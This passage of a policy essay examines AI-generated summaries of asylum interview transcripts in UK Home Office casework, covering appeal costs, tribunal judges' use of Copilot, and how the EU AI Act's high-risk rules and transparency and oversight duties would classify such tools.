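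The cost of appeals strengthens this argument. The lawyers cite a report in The Times that each appeal costs about £4,000. If a caseworker's time costs £40 an hour, a 72-minute reading costs £48, and the readings would pay for themselves if they prevented one appeal for about every 80 cases read.

Sending applicants the summary would take less of the department's time. They can already correct the transcript, so letting them correct the summary would extend an existing right. Because some would try to improve their story, an official could accept only corrections that the transcript or the recording supports, and treat anything else as new evidence. A more serious problem is that someone with a lawyer and good English will find mistakes more easily than someone with neither, and a person who has survived torture may not want to read about it again.

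Neither check can recover a fact that the interviewer never asked about. The department allots two hours for the main interview, with limited extensions, and more than 80% of the decision-makers in Tuckett's survey said two hours was too short for a thorough interview. Inspectors found that some interviewers asked applicants to limit their answers. The UN refugee agency's audit of Home Office interviews, quoted by Electronic Immigration Network, recommended fewer quiz-like questions and more opportunity to give a free account. If the interviewer had cut off the man in our example before he mentioned his mother's house, no one reading the transcript would learn of the visit.

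He can describe it again on appeal. But immigration judges may now use a restricted version of Copilot to summarise the evidence, though not to analyse it, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. If a judge's summary also neglected the middle of the transcript, it could omit the same fact again. At a hearing, however, the man or his lawyer can show the judge the page where the fact appears.

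### How the EU's AI Act would classify these tools

The AI Act does not bind the Home Office, but asylum offices in the EU could buy similar software. A tool that scored the credibility of an applicant's account would clearly be high-risk under Annex III.

A summary tool is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, neutral summaries of interviews can qualify for the exemption in Article 6(3), but not where the output materially influences the examination of a case. Software that shortens a 50-page transcript to one or two pages has to select the facts that seem to matter, and that selection is part of assessing the claim, even if the provider says the software merely shortens the text. A summary that caseworkers read instead of the transcript should therefore be high-risk, while one they use only to find passages in the transcript might not be.

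The same software could therefore count as preparatory or as part of examining the claim, depending on how an office uses it. The provider makes the initial assessment, often before it knows how busy the caseworkers will be. The policy tool raises the same difficulty. A search engine that returns the relevant page of a country note looks preparatory, but a tool that writes the policy basis for a particular refusal comes much closer to examining the claim.

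The classification matters to applicants because, under Article 26(11), an authority must tell a person when it uses a high-risk system from Annex III to help make a decision about them. The Home Office does not tell applicants. The general oversight duty in Article 14 would also apply, so the provider would have to enable caseworkers to interpret and disregard the summary. Arguably, the summary should therefore include references to the transcript, since a caseworker can hardly judge a sentence without finding its source. But neither the oversight duty nor the two-person rule would require anyone to read the transcript.
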